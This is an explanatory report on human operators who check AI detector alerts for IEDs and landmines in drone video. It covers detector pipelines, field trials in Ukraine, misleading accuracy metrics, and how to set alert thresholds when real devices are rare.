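# Human Operators Who Check AI Alerts for Improvised Explosive Devices in Drone Video

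## The operator's task and the stakes of error

An improvised explosive device (IED) is a bomb made or adapted outside regular military production. Armed groups use IEDs against soldiers, police and civilians, and many work as landmines. The United Nations Secretary-General's report *Assistance in Mine Action* (2025) describes them as "often anti-personnel mines of an improvised nature". Searching for IEDs therefore overlaps with mine clearance, and the same teams often do both.

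A person who searches on foot has to come close to any explosive device that is there. If a drone takes the first look instead, the worst likely loss is the aircraft. In *Determining the Value of UAVs in Iraq*, Alford, Curran and Cole (2018) describe a trial in which the clearance company Janus Global Operations flew a small commercial quadcopter over open ground, buildings, warehouses and routes where staff had set out test devices. They concluded that drones could help teams check routes, confirm suspected hazards and see into places with restricted access. The people watching the screen in that trial had to look for the devices themselves, with no software to mark anything.

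In the newer arrangement, software called a detector examines the imagery and scores possible devices. When a score is high enough, the detector raises an alert, usually a box or other mark on the picture. The operator watches the imagery and judges the alerts, and in small teams may also be the pilot. For each alert, the operator looks at the marked spot, zooms in or asks for another pass, and decides whether to report a device to the disposal team, convoy commander or survey manager who will act on it. The operator must also divide attention between checking alerts and searching the unmarked ground, because the detector may have missed something there.

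### Live video and recorded images

Operators do this work either during the flight or after it, and the difference matters for almost everything that can go wrong.

In live video, each spot on the ground is visible only briefly as the drone flies past. If the camera shows 40 metres of road at a time and the drone flies at 5 metres per second, a spot stays on screen for eight seconds. The operator has less time than that if the alert comes late or another alert is open. The operator can send the drone back for a second look, but each extra pass uses battery. The aircraft in the Iraq trial had a listed flight time of 30 minutes but flew for only 20 to 25. Its pilot watched the feed on a phone, a tablet or a small screen on the controller while steering around obstacles, and the picture lost resolution whenever the signal weakened.

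Alford and colleagues recommend recording video at a higher resolution than the live feed, because someone at a laptop can pause the footage, enlarge it and find a detail that the pilot never saw. A trained person searching live video can therefore miss a device even when it is in the picture they are looking at.

The difficulty here is the volume of imagery. The HALO Trust, the largest humanitarian mine-clearance organisation, stitches thousands of drone photographs into a map of each site, and an analyst then looks for signs of mines. According to The HALO Trust's *Using drones and AI to eradicate landmines*, this takes three to five days for an average minefield, and HALO hopes that AI will cut it to hours. CISR's *Drones and Tech Revolutionizing Landmine Clearance* (2025) reports that in Ukraine in 2024 HALO logged more than 85,800 minutes of drone flight and identified over 11,000 hazards.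 That averages one hazard for about every eight minutes of flight, over land already known or suspected to be contaminated. In Sandboxx News's *Ukraine is the world's largest minefield*, HALO's head of research, Matthew Abercrombie, said that the bottleneck was analysing the imagery in time for it to be useful. An analyst working from recorded images therefore has a deadline for the whole set of images, not for each one. A second analyst can also check the first one's work, which is rarely possible in a live search.

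### Hits, misses, false alarms and correct rejections

Every judgement about a place ends in one of four ways, depending on what the operator reports and what is really there.

| | A device is there | No device is there |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **The operator reports a device** | **Hit.** The operator reports an object on a farm track, and the disposal team finds a bomb. | **False alarm.** The operator reports an object at the roadside, and the team finds an empty paint tin. |
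| **The operator reports nothing** | **Miss.** The operator calls a stretch of road clear, and it holds a device. | **Correct rejection.** The operator looks at a dark shape in a field and rightly dismisses it as a tree stump. |

The same four terms describe the detector's own results, which can differ from the operator's. If the detector marks the tree stump and the operator dismisses the mark, the detector has produced a false alarm and the operator a correct rejection. If the detector fails to mark a real device but the operator spots it, the detector has a miss and the operator a hit. Corrections like these are the reason to have an operator. But the operator can also do damage by accepting a false alert or, worse, by dismissing a correct one, in which case the search fails even though the detector found the device. A detector's accuracy alone is therefore not enough to judge how safe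 the search is.

### The cost of a miss

The most obvious consequence of error is death and injury. Landmines and unexploded ordnance killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, 10% more than in 2024, according to the yearly Landmine Monitor count reported in MAG's *2026 Landmine Monitor out now* (2026). Civilians made up 84% of the victims. At least 1,955 of the victims died, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *Mørkt år for minerydding* (2026).

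Those totals combine improvised mines with factory-made mines and leftover shells. The most recent figure for improvised mines alone is for 2024. MAG's *2025 Landmine Monitor out now* (2025) reports that they caused 2,077 casualties that year, more than any other type of device. The 10% rise implies a total of about 6,300 casualties for 2024, so improvised mines caused roughly a third.

IEDs account for a much smaller share of the harm in a different count. Action on Armed Violence (2026), a charity that tallies casualties from English-language news reports, recorded 45,362 civilians killed or injured by explosive weapons of all kinds in 2025, and attributed 4% of them, about 1,800 people, to IEDs. From 2010 to 2022, the same project had attributed 49% of civilian casualties to IEDs, or more than 11,000 people a year, according to figures on ReliefWeb (2023). The share fell partly because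 air attacks increased and now cause most of the harm in this count, but the number of IED casualties also dropped steeply. The true figure for 2025 is probably higher than 1,800, since English-language news may miss people hurt in remote districts. Landmine Monitor's *Major Findings* (2025) still lists at least 25 parties to the Mine Ban Treaty with known or suspected contamination from improvised mines.

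These counts show how much harm the devices do, and so what is at stake when an operator overlooks one. They do not separate out the casualties that followed a failed search.

A missed device can also harm people long after the flight. When an operator reports nothing, someone may declare a road or field safe. According to UNMAS's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), the UN Mine Action Service verified 14,800 km of routes in Western Sahara in 2025 and worked with the World Food Programme in Sudan to assess and clear roads for food deliveries. Every driver who follows the searchers depends on their judgment, whatever tools they use. UN News (2026) describes a proposal to use AI and sensors to judge whether a field is free of mines, and then to run heavy rollers over it to convince farmers that they can take a tractor in. Without the second, physical check that the rollers provide, farmers would be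 relying on a detector that raised no alert and an operator who saw no reason to disagree.

A miss is also harder to discover than a false alarm. If an operator reports a paint tin as a bomb, a disposal team soon finds the mistake, but nobody goes out to check the places the operator passed as clear. An operator can miss several devices and not learn of any of them until one explodes.

### The cost of a false alarm

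The first effect of a false alarm is delay, as a convoy halts or a survey team marks off ground and waits for specialists. James Cowan, HALO's chief executive, told Computer Weekly that the organisation has to map the boundaries of danger areas before it begins the "expensive and time-consuming process of clearing". False reports enlarge those areas, and clearance teams then spend days on ground that contains no explosives.

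A false alarm can also get people hurt. Somebody usually has to go and look, and a halted convoy or a team on foot may be within range of an attacker or near a device that no one has found.

Wrongly suspecting land also harms people who live nearby, because a suspected field lies idle whether or not it holds a mine. UN DCO's *Clearing the Path for the Future* attributes the economic losses from contamination in Ukraine mostly to reduced land use, disrupted transport and declining economic activity, and wrongly suspected land adds to all of these. In Ethiopia, UNMAS supported a clean-up of the national database that aimed to cut the recorded area of landmine contamination by more than half. Those records did not come from AI alerts, but they suggest how much land a country can record as dangerous without good evidence.

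The most serious false alarms are those that lead to the use of force. An operator who reports a bomb may also cause the people beside it to be targeted. In Kabul in August 2021, for example, US forces mistook a civilian's car for one carrying explosives and killed ten people.

Nobody appears to have published measurements of how much time or money false alarms waste in this work, or how many injuries they cause. Most single false alarms surely do far less harm than a miss that kills someone. The comparison is harder when there are hundreds of false alarms, or when someone with a weapon believes one.

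### Where operators work with alerts

Humanitarian survey in Ukraine is the best-documented setting. Officials estimate that more than 132,000 square kilometres there remain contaminated, an area about the size of Greece, and HALO now uses AI to analyse its drone imagery, according to The Star's *Man, machine and AI combine in battle to clear Ukraine of mines* (2026). Kiprinform's *HALO Trust uses AI and remote machinery to speed up demining efforts* reports that HALO put the accuracy at around 70%. Norwegian People's Aid, another clearance organisation, has run an 18-month field study of AI-analysed imagery in Ukraine. Both organisations use Spotlight AI, a detector from the American company Safe Pro Group, according to *Landmine Recognition*, a summary of reporting by the magazine IEEE Spectrum.

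These organisations apply detectors to images of real minefields, but HALO has called its own AI work a pilot. A tool that is right about 70% of the time also leaves a lot for a person to check. Geo Week News (2026) quotes a specialist who says the mine action community is cautious about AI "because mistakes are deadly".

Other Ukrainian projects are in development or on trial. UNDP's *AI for demining* (2025) describes a two-day hackathon in Kyiv in July 2025, where about 50 participants processed some 30,000 field images to train detectors and the winning team received $2,000 to continue. Odessa Journal's *Drones, robots and AI trialed in Ukraine's humanitarian demining exercise* reports that clearance organisations, manufacturers and officials tried out drones and AI tools at a two-day exercise on a Ukrainian test site.

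The other main setting is military route search, in which soldiers or contractors check a road before vehicles use it. Much less public information is available about this setting. CSIS's *Understanding the Military AI Ecosystem of Ukraine*, a study by a Washington research institute with data up to 2024, lists demining among six main military uses of AI in Ukraine, but finds that military AI there is largely experimental and mostly supports human decisions. The Iraq trial shows that drones can help with route checks, but it did not use alerts. Armies may well have detectors in service that they do not discuss. The public evidence supports describing AI alerts for route search as a technology under test, but does not show that soldiers routinely depend on them.

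Bomb disposal specialists generally want a person to make the final decision. *Human-Machine Teaming*, an opinion piece from NATO's centre of excellence for explosive ordnance disposal (EOD COE), argues that operators must do so to avoid missing rare or worst-case situations. It offers no data on whether operators catch them.

### How much research tests this task

Very few experiments have measured what people report when they view drone imagery in which a detector has marked possible IEDs. Most evidence about these operators comes from research on similar tasks.

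Research on finding mines in aerial images is the closest to this task because the viewpoint and the consequences of error are similar. But factory-made mines come in known models, unlike IEDs, so results for mines may overstate how well both the detector and the operator would perform on IEDs. Simulated drone missions reproduce the moving video, the alerts and the competing demands of flight, but their targets are often vehicles or people, and their participants are often students who face no consequences for mistakes.

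Much of the other evidence comes from airport baggage screening and the reading of medical scans. In both, trained people search images for something rare and dangerous, sometimes with software marking suspicious spots, and researchers can study far more cases than they could in a minefield. But a bag or a scan is a bounded image of a familiar kind, while a road extends for kilometres through changing ground. A screener can also have a doubtful bag opened with little risk, whereas checking a doubtful spot in drone video may mean sending a person to walk up to a bomb.

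## How a detector turns drone imagery into alerts

A detector turns a camera image into a box on the operator's screen in several steps, each of which can lose a real device or add a false one. Later steps rarely correct these errors. If the camera records a device as a smudge, for example, the software has only the smudge to work with.

### From the camera to the network

Most survey drones carry a colour camera, which records visible light. Thermal cameras record the heat that surfaces give off, and multispectral cameras record several narrow bands of light, including some that people cannot see. *A False-Positive-Centric Framework for Object Detection Disambiguation* (2025) compares the three over a test field in Oklahoma with 143 inert items. From a height of 12 metres, 96.6% of the items visible on the surface had an identifiable shape or feature in the colour images, compared with 42.5%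 in the multispectral images and 26.3% in the thermal ones. The colour camera's finer resolution explains part of the gap, but colour beat thermal even at equal numbers of pixels. These figures are an upper limit for a real search, because the researchers already knew where the items were.

Only 47.6% of the items in the colour images looked unlike anything else. The others could be mistaken for a harmless object. According to the study, neither more training data nor a better network can remove that ambiguity, so some false alarms are unavoidable.

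Height matters as well. The number of pixels on an object is

pixels on object = (object length ÷ ground length of one pixel)²

and the ground length of a pixel grows in proportion to height, so doubling the height leaves a quarter of the pixels. In the Oklahoma colour images, every item was identifiable once it covered about 125 pixels, roughly an 11-by-11 square. A low flight gets more pixels onto each object but covers less ground per battery.

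Software then has to fit the image to the network, which usually accepts only a small picture. In *SULAND_v2*, a comparison of 35 mine detectors, Lekhak, Pulakurthi and colleagues (2026) gave most of the detectors pictures 640 pixels square. Shrinking a photograph of 4,608 by 3,456 pixels to that width would reduce an object covering 125 pixels to two or three. The usual remedy is to cut the photograph into tiles and examine each at full resolution. A photograph of this size needs about 48 tiles, with some overlap so that a device on the edge of one appears whole in the next. A live system may not have time for 48 passes per frame and would then have to shrink the picture or skip frames.

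### From the network to the screen

People draw boxes around the devices in thousands of images, and training adjusts the network until its boxes resemble theirs. Given a new tile, the network produces boxes, each with a label and a score, usually between 0 and 1. YOLO ("You Only Look Once"), a widely used family of networks, does this in a single pass, while the older Faster R-CNN first picks out candidate regions and then classifies each one. A high score means that a patch of ground resembles the training examples, but the score is not automatically the probability that a device is there. The network can give a high score to a stone with the right outline and a low score to a real device in unfamiliar light.

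The boxes people draw also contain errors. Lekhak and colleagues checked an existing public set of 33,771 images of replica and inert mines, frame by frame, and redrew the boxes. In the part of the set used for training and ordinary testing, the original boxes matched only 51.1% of the corrected ones. When a mine has no box, the network learns to treat it as background. Box errors also distort test results. The networks' detections scored 87.5% on average against the corrected boxes, but the same detections scored 43.0% against the originals. A published accuracy figure can therefore be far off even before the detector is tried on new ground.

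Next, software merges duplicates. The network often draws several boxes around one object, so the software keeps the one with the highest score and deletes those that overlap it heavily. The same object also appears again in the next frame. In video, a tracker links boxes that seem to follow the same object, as Holmen and Khaksar did to map weeds in Norwegian grassland. With still photographs, software can calculate where each box falls on the ground and combine boxes that land close together. Photographs from the Oklahoma flights overlapped by 80% along the flight path and 75% to the side, so each spot appears in about 20 photographs, and one stone could raise 20 alerts without merging. But merging can also hide a device. Red Sky Alliance's *detecting plastic butterfly landmines from the air*, a summary of a mine-detection study, gives an average position error of about 1.75 metres, so two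 devices a metre apart can easily become one alert.

The software then discards every box that scores below a threshold. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but increases misses. The remaining boxes appear on the screen as marks, which draw the operator's attention.

Detection in live video has to be fast, because a late alert leaves the operator less time to look, but speed can conflict with accuracy. In tests by Lekhak and colleagues, a small YOLO network processed about 400 frames per second on a data-centre processor. RF-DETR-Large, the network that performed best in new surroundings, processed only 22, too few to keep up with ordinary video at 30 frames per second. A computer carried on a drone or in a vehicle would usually be slower still.

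### Four ways to count the same errors

Studies report a detector's errors per image, per object, per hectare or per hour of video, and the same performance can produce very different numbers. Suppose a drone flies at 5 metres per second for an hour and films 18 km of road at 30 frames per second, covering a strip 20 metres wide. The strip contains ten devices. The detector marks seven of them, along with 18 harmless objects that each stay marked for two seconds.

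| Unit | Result of this invented flight |
| --- | --- |
| Per image | 1% of frames contain a false mark |
| Per object | 7 of 10 devices marked, a hit rate of 70% |
| Per hectare | 0.5 false alarms |
| Per hour of video | 18 false alarms and 7 hits, so 25 alerts |

Here, a detector that wrongly marks 1% of frames raises a false alarm about every three minutes. If the drone flies twice as fast, it covers twice as much of the same kind of road in the same time. Each false mark lasts half as long, so the share of frames with a false mark stays at 1%, but the operator gets 50 alerts an hour.

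A hit rate of 70% per object doesn't show how many harmless objects the detector also marked. The share of alerts that are correct (the positive predictive value, which computer scientists call precision) does account for them, but it also depends on how many devices are present. It is 28% on this road. If the road had one device instead of ten, it would fall below 4% with the same detector.

For an operator watching live video, the useful number is alerts per hour, counted after merging:

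alerts per hour = hectares searched per hour × (false alarms per hectare + devices per hectare × hit rate)

For recorded images, an analyst can estimate the total number of false alarms by multiplying the rate per hectare by the number of hectares in the batch. UNDP reports that Ukrainian emergency-service teams scanned over 360 hectares with an aerial detection system in a five-month pilot. At a hypothetical rate of 0.5 false alarms per hectare, a detector would produce about 180 false alarms over an area that size.

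False alarms per hectare is the figure most often missing from test results. Lekhak and colleagues want developers to examine it before any field use, though their own benchmark scores images. *Human-in-the-Loop Signature Bootstrapping for UAV Hyperspectral PFM-1 Mine Detection* (2026) comes closer to measuring the operator's workload by counting how many candidates a simulated reviewer had to check before confirming all seven mine locations in a test area. The best algorithm needed nine checks, two others needed 22 and 38, and variants of a fourth needed thousands. This count is good for comparing algorithms, but in a real search nobody knows how many devices there are, so the reviewer cannot tell when to stop.

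### Familiar ground and new ground

The best-known figures in this field come from work on the PFM-1, a small plastic mine that aircraft and artillery scatter over wide areas. *Applying Deep Learning to Automate UAV-Based Detection of Scatterable Landmines* (Baur, Steinberg and colleagues, 2020) reports two tests of a Faster R-CNN network. In the first, the network trained on a random 70% of the pooled images from seven drone flights and scored 99.3% on the other 30%. In the second, it trained on six flights from 2019 and scored 71.5% on a separate flight from 2017.

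The random split made the first test easy. Each flight contributed images to both training and testing, so the test images had the same backgrounds and lighting as the training images. Testing on the separate flight is much closer to using a detector in a new field.

Both numbers are mean average precision, a score that summarises performance over all possible thresholds, though people often quote them as accuracy. A detector gets 100% if it finds every real object and ranks each above every false one. An operator works at one threshold, so a score of 71.5% does not mean that alerts would appear for 71.5% of the mines. Baur, Steinberg and colleagues (2021) report in *How to Implement Drones and Machine Learning to Reduce Time* that a larger dataset later raised the score to 91.8%. How well that score predicts performance on new ground depends on whether the test images came from flights left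 out of training.

A newer study from the same university, Binghamton, found that hit rates fell sharply on new images. In *Deep Learning and Multiview-Based Detection of Scatterable PFM-1 Landmines*, Karwandyar, Pingel and Nikulin (2026) trained one YOLO model on images of the mine alone and another on the same images plus a large collection of images of everyday objects. They tested both on a separately collected set of images showing an inert mine and 3D-printed replicas. The mine-only model's hit rate fell from 93% on familiar images to 24% on new ones, and the other model's fell from 85% to 14%, according to Rock-Torcivia (2026) in *AI landmine detection reveals bigger problems in computer vision testing*.

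On the new images, the mine-only model missed about three quarters of the mines, but 74% of its detections were correct, up from 57% on the familiar images. An operator who judged the detector only by its alerts would think well of it, because nothing on the screen marks the mines it missed.

A hit rate of 14% can be useful for some jobs. Binghamton University (2026) describes the method as a first pass to decide whether an area deserves suspicion. If a field contains 20 mines and the detector has an independent 14% chance of finding each one, it has about a 95% chance (1 − 0.86²⁰) of marking at least one. The real chance is probably lower, because whatever hides one mine often hides its neighbours, but having many mines to find still improves the odds. A single IED on a road offers no such advantage, so the chance of detecting it is still 14%.

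Some detectors lose more accuracy than others on new ground. Lekhak and colleagues trained 35 detectors on images from Italy, then tested them on other Italian images and on images from the United States. All of them were less accurate on the US images. A buyer going by the Italian results alone would have picked the small YOLO network with the best overall score, but its hit rate fell from 84.7% in Italy to 39.7% in the United States, while RF-DETR-Large's fell from 80.5% to 67.5%.

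Even 67.5% may overstate what a drone would achieve, because the camera was on a ground robot and the targets were replicas or inert mines of only two types. Mines were also unusually common, appearing in about four of every five American images. By contrast, Defense Advancement's *AI Edge Technology Demonstrated for Mine Detection in U.S. Army Exercise* reports that Safe Pro's training set from Ukraine has 2.6 million drone images with 47,000 confirmed detections, or one for every 55 images. If targets were that rare, a far larger share of a detector's alerts would be false.

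### The Ukraine field trial

Fewer tests have taken place outdoors with real ordnance. *Phase II Testing of UAV/Sensor Systems* (Crowther and Shepel, 2024) describes the most informative one, a trial that the UN Development Programme held in central Ukraine in May 2024. Seven organisations each had two days to survey two areas with their own drones, sensors and software. One area imitated a confirmed minefield, with 27 items on 1.44 hectares (about 19 per hectare). The other imitated land only suspected of being mined, with 6 items on 5.75 hectares (about one per hectare). All the items were real mines and munitions with their explosives removed.

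The two best teams each found more than 55% of the items across both areas. In the dense area, the team labelled organisation four used only ordinary cameras and found 78% of the surface items. Organisation seven added a magnetometer, which senses metal, and found 71% of the metal items. Organisation five, with cameras, a magnetometer and an electromagnetic sensor, found 50% of the metal items. Organisation three relied on visual sensors and found 54% of the plastic items, about the same as organisation seven.

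These results cover whole systems, including any human analysis by each team, so they do not measure the detector alone. The organisers had also put the items out only the day before, which probably made some easier to spot than they would be in an old minefield.

The trial yielded much less information about false alarms. The sparse area was intended partly to measure them, but faulty equipment, wartime flight bans and wind kept four of the seven teams from surveying it. Scrap already lying on the range also distorted the calculations, and Crowther and Shepel publish no count of false detections for any system. One team, whose tools included AI object recognition, did find the only PFM-1 in the sparse area. But without a count of the other objects that team marked across the 5.75 hectares, nobody can tell how much checking an operator would have had to do to find it.

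Norwegian People's Aid's *AI and Non-Technical Survey* reports a six-week comparison in 2025 between a survey team that used AI image analysis and one that did not. The team with AI identified more than twice as much confirmed hazardous area per person-hour, but it did not complete survey tasks significantly faster. Because there was only one team on each side, differences in skill or assigned land could explain part of the gap. The result supports using detectors in surveys, but it measures team output and can't be used to calculate a miss rate.

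### IEDs and the limits of surface images

None of these results gives an error rate for IEDs alone, and no such figure for drone imagery appears to have been published in 2025 or 2026. Only seven of the 143 items in the Oklahoma field are IEDs. Detecting all seven would be weak evidence of a high hit rate, because a detector with a true hit rate of only 65% would still do so about one time in 20.

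IEDs do not come in known models as factory-made mines do, so one option is to retrain the network often. ADS's *Dstl trials AI-powered drones for rapid explosives detection* (2026) describes a British Army trial with dozens of replica mines, in which developers showed that they could quickly retrain their models to recognise new types of threat. But retraining requires examples, so a detector is weakest when a design first appears.

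A camera records only surfaces. *A Comparative Evaluation of UAV-Based Remote Sensing and Geophysical Techniques* (2026), which draws on 34 datasets from a seeded test site, reports a 94.8% detection rate for surface items in colour imagery. Detecting buried items requires other sensors, which also miss some. In the Ukraine trial, the teams together found every surface item but only 60% of the buried ones, even with all their sensors combined. When a detector that uses colour images raises no alert, nothing it detected on the surface scored above its threshold, and the ground underneath has not been examined. Lekhak and colleagues therefore support using such images to decide where to inspect first, but reject them as an autonomous basis for declaring an area safe.

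## Setting the alert threshold when real devices are rare

Whoever configures a detector has to choose a threshold, which sets the balance between misses and false alarms. The choice is hard because nearly everything a drone films is harmless, so even an excellent detector produces mostly false alarms.

### Sensitivity and threshold

Signal detection theory, a mathematical account of yes-or-no judgements, separates how good a detector is from how readily it raises an alert. Suppose a detector scores every object along a road, giving mostly low scores to harmless objects and mostly high scores to devices. The two sets of scores can be drawn as bell curves, which overlap because some stones and devices look alike. The threshold is a vertical line across both curves, and the detector raises an alert for every object to the right of it.

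The distance between the centres of the curves, measured in standard deviations, is the detector's sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime". It follows from two rates that a test can measure:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless objects that the detector marks. The function z converts a share into a position on a standard bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 90% becomes 1.28 and 1% becomes −2.33. A detector that marks 90% of devices and 1% of harmless objects therefore has a d′ of about 3.6. If d′ is zero, the detector cannot distinguish devices from harmless objects.

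Moving the threshold leaves d′ unchanged. Knocton, Hunter and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, used a simulated detector of naval mines in sonar images at two settings. It marked 78% of the mines and 12% of the images without a mine at the higher threshold, and 90% and 24% at the lower one. At both settings, d′ was about 2 and accuracy was 83%, so a buyer who knew only the accuracy could not tell that the detector missed more than twice as many mines at the higher threshold. The threshold can be changed in the settings, but raising d′ requires a better camera, better training images or a better network.

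### Why most alerts are false

The positive predictive value (PPV), the share of alerts that are correct, depends on the hit rate, the false-alarm rate and the base rate, which is the share of examined objects that really are devices:

PPV = (hit rate × base rate) ÷ [hit rate × base rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − base rate)]

In a hypothetical search, a detector scores 10,000 candidate objects, 5 of which are devices (a base rate of 0.05%). With a 90% hit rate and a 1% false-alarm rate, it flags an average of 4.5 devices and about 100 of the 9,995 harmless objects. The operator gets about 104 alerts, and only about 4% of them are for real devices.

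If the threshold is raised until the false-alarm rate is 0.1%, z(false-alarm rate) is −3.09. Since d′ is still 3.6, z(hit rate) must be about 0.52, which corresponds to a hit rate of 70%. The detector then marks 3.5 devices and 10 harmless objects.

| | False-alarm rate of 1% | False-alarm rate of 0.1% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hit rate | 90% | 70% |
| Correct alerts | 4.5 | 3.5 |
| False alarms | 100 | 10 |
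| All alerts | 104 | 13 |
| Share of alerts that are correct | 4% | 26% |
| Devices missed | 0.5 | 1.5 |

The higher threshold results in about 90 fewer false alarms for the operator and, on average, one more missed device. Roughly three in four alerts are still false. For half of the alerts to be correct while the AI marks 90% of devices, the false-alarm rate would have to be 0.045%, which requires a d′ of about 4.6.

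Mine clearance has produced a base rate close to five in 10,000, although that figure may look artificially low. According to RAND's *$50 Million Effort Needed to Speed Removal of Deadly Landmines* (2003), teams in Cambodia detected 200 million items between 1992 and 1998, of which 90,000 (4.5 in 10,000) were anti-personnel mines or explosives. Those teams used metal detectors, which respond to any scrap of metal, but a drone camera would pick out a different set of harmless objects.

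The same arithmetic applies wherever dangerous events are rare. *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems* explains it for collision warnings in cars, and *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) describes it as a main cause of alert fatigue among network security analysts. Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995) point out that positive predictive value (PPV) is often low even for very sensitive detectors with very strict thresholds.

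Some common test scores can make a poor detector look good when real devices are rare. A detector that never raised an alert would be right about 99.95% of the objects in the invented search. Another common score is the area under the ROC curve, which plots the hit rate against the false-alarm rate at every possible threshold. The area is the chance that a randomly chosen target scores higher than a randomly chosen piece of background. *Benchmarking Deep Learning and Statistical Target Detection Methods for PFM-1 Landmine Detection* (2026) cautions that this score can look too good when background vastly outnumbers targets. In the drone image used in *Human-in-the-Loop Signature Bootstrapping for UAV Hyperspectral PFM-1 Mine Detection*, only 248 of 5.9 million pixels belonged to mines. One algorithm had an area of 0.994 out of 1, but its average precision, which reflects how many of the marked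 pixels are correct, was only 0.04.

The worked example also assumes that scores follow bell curves far into the tails, and real scores may not. If a road has a few dozen harmless objects that look just like devices, they will score as high as devices do, and the false-alarm rate may never reach 0.1% at a useful hit rate. Finding out requires testing the detector on tens of thousands of harmless objects from similar ground.

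### A cost rule for the threshold

If a miss is worse than a false alarm, how many false alarms are worth accepting to avoid one miss? Let q be the probability that a particular object is a device, given its score. Let C_FA be the cost of a false alarm and C_miss the cost of a miss, and count correct decisions as costing nothing. Raising an alert has an expected cost of (1 − q) × C_FA, and staying silent has an expected cost of q × C_miss. An alert is the cheaper choice when

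(1 − q) × C_FA < q × C_miss

Adding q × C_FA to both sides gives C_FA < q × (C_FA + C_miss), and therefore

q > C_FA ÷ (C_FA + C_miss)

If a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a needless check, the detector should raise an alert whenever the probability of a device exceeds 1 in 1,001, or about 0.1%. In *User Settings of Cue Thresholds for Binary Categorization Decisions*, Botzer, Meyer and colleagues give a more general inequality that also includes the values of hits and correct rejections, and reduces to this rule when both are zero.

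In the invented search, the rule gives a threshold even lower than the one that produced 104 alerts. If each false alarm counts as 1 and each miss as 1,000, the total is about 600 for the setting with a 1% false-alarm rate and about 1,520 for the setting with a 0.1% rate. The setting with the lowest total, about 500, marks 95% of the devices and 2.3% of the harmless objects. It produces about 234 alerts, 98% of them false. The higher threshold in the table would be better than the lower one only if a miss counted less than about 90 times as much as a false alarm.

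The rule requires a probability, but a detector's raw score is not one. Developers can convert scores to probabilities by checking how often objects with a given score turn out to be real, as *Evidence of Absence* (2026) does for a system that uses sound to warn drivers of hidden hazards. This takes a lot of data when devices are rare. If objects with a certain score have a 0.1% chance of being devices, a team that checks 1,000 of them has a 37% chance of finding none.

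### Why designers choose low thresholds

Wickens, Dixon and colleagues (2005) observe in *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights* that designers of alerting systems generally set alert thresholds low. Knocton and colleagues report that thresholds for naval mine detectors are also generally set low, although navies do not publish the settings they use.

The main reason is the harm a miss can do. A second is that an operator checks the alerts before they reach the disposal team. The operator can dismiss a tree stump in a few seconds, which does much less harm than a false report that stops a convoy, so C_FA seems tiny to the designer. But an operator watching live video may have no chance to find a device that the detector left unmarked. Blame probably matters too. If the detector fails to mark a bomb, people will ask the developer why, but if it marks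 the bomb among 200 other objects and the operator dismisses it, they are more likely to question the operator.

These are good reasons for a low threshold, but not for an unlimited number of alerts.

### Where the cost rule fails

The cost rule gives every false alarm the same weight, whether it is the first in an hour or the two-hundredth. That is wrong for a human operator, partly because the operator's time is limited. Suppose the drone passes the 10,000 objects in one hour and the operator needs 20 seconds to examine each alert. Thirteen alerts take less than five minutes. Examining 104 alerts takes about 35 minutes, which leaves about 25 for searching the unmarked ground. The 234 alerts at the threshold the rule selects would take 78 minutes, more than the hour available. At that point, each additional false alarm makes the operator rush or skip another alert, which could be one of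 the few correct ones.

Frequent false alarms can also make people respond more slowly or ignore alerts. In *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014), participants who could not check the alarms ended up responding to only about 16% of them when one in ten was correct. The effect was much smaller when participants could check, as drone operators usually can by looking at the video.

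Even a modest weakening is enough to change which threshold is better. If the operator finds only devices that the detector has marked, then

devices reported = devices present × detector's hit rate × share of correct alerts that the operator accepts

In the hypothetical search, an operator who accepts every correct alert reports 3.5 devices at the higher threshold. At the lower threshold, the system correctly flags 4.5 devices, but the operator also has to examine about 90 more harmless objects. If those extra false alarms lead the operator to accept fewer than 78% of the correct alerts, the operator will report fewer devices than at the higher threshold.

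Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, mathematically modelled the machine and the person as two imperfect detectors whose errors partly overlap. They found that the threshold that works best for the machine alone is not the best one for the pair, and that designers can improve the pair's performance a lot by considering the operator's workload when they choose it. A developer who tunes a detector on stored images, with no operator present, is therefore likely to choose the wrong threshold.

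One alternative is to start with the number of false alarms an operator can handle and then find the lowest threshold that stays within it. *Evidence of Absence* uses this method, which statisticians call the Neyman–Pearson approach. Limiting false alarms to 1%, 2% and 5% of the time windows examined resulted in 58, 107 and 262 false alarms per hour of driving, so even the strictest limit produced about one a minute. These estimates are rough because they come from only about six minutes of hazard-free recordings, in which a single alarm adds nearly ten to the hourly rate.

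A budget of checks limits the workload but doesn't show whether any devices remain unfound. In the hyperspectral mine study, one algorithm led the simulated reviewer to six of the seven mines within 36 checks, but the seventh took 2,897. A reviewer with a budget of 100 checks would have stopped after more than 60 harmless objects in a row and could reasonably have thought that no mines were left.

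### Base rates in the laboratory

Experiments could show how much a low threshold weakens an operator's response, but most of them use far too many targets to do so. Researchers make targets common because they would otherwise learn almost nothing about hits and misses. If five objects in 10,000 were devices and each participant judged 200 objects, about nine participants in ten would never see a device.

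Wickens and Colcombe's *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display* appears to strongly support low thresholds. Student pilots steered a cursor while watching a traffic display for aircraft on a collision course. About half the aircraft were threats. In the first experiment, twelve pilots used an alerting system that produced as many false alarms as misses. In the second, another twelve used a system with a lower threshold, which produced four false alarms for every miss. The pilots with the lower threshold distinguished threats from harmless traffic much better (a d′ of 3.38 against 1.89) and also steered more accurately. Wickens and Colcombe could not fully explain such a large gain, and the alerting system itself was slightly better in the second experiment.

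About 70% of the alerts in that second experiment were correct. The table shows how the PPV in three experiments would change if the alerting systems kept their hit and false-alarm rates but only five in 10,000 objects were real targets.

| Experiment | Base rate used | Correct alerts in the experiment | Correct alerts at a base rate of 0.05% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Knocton and colleagues, higher threshold | 50% | 87% | 0.3% |
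| Knocton and colleagues, lower threshold | 50% | 79% | 0.2% |
| Wickens and Colcombe, lower threshold | about 50% | about 70% | 0.1% |
| Manzey and colleagues, rarest targets | about 5% | 10% | 0.1% |

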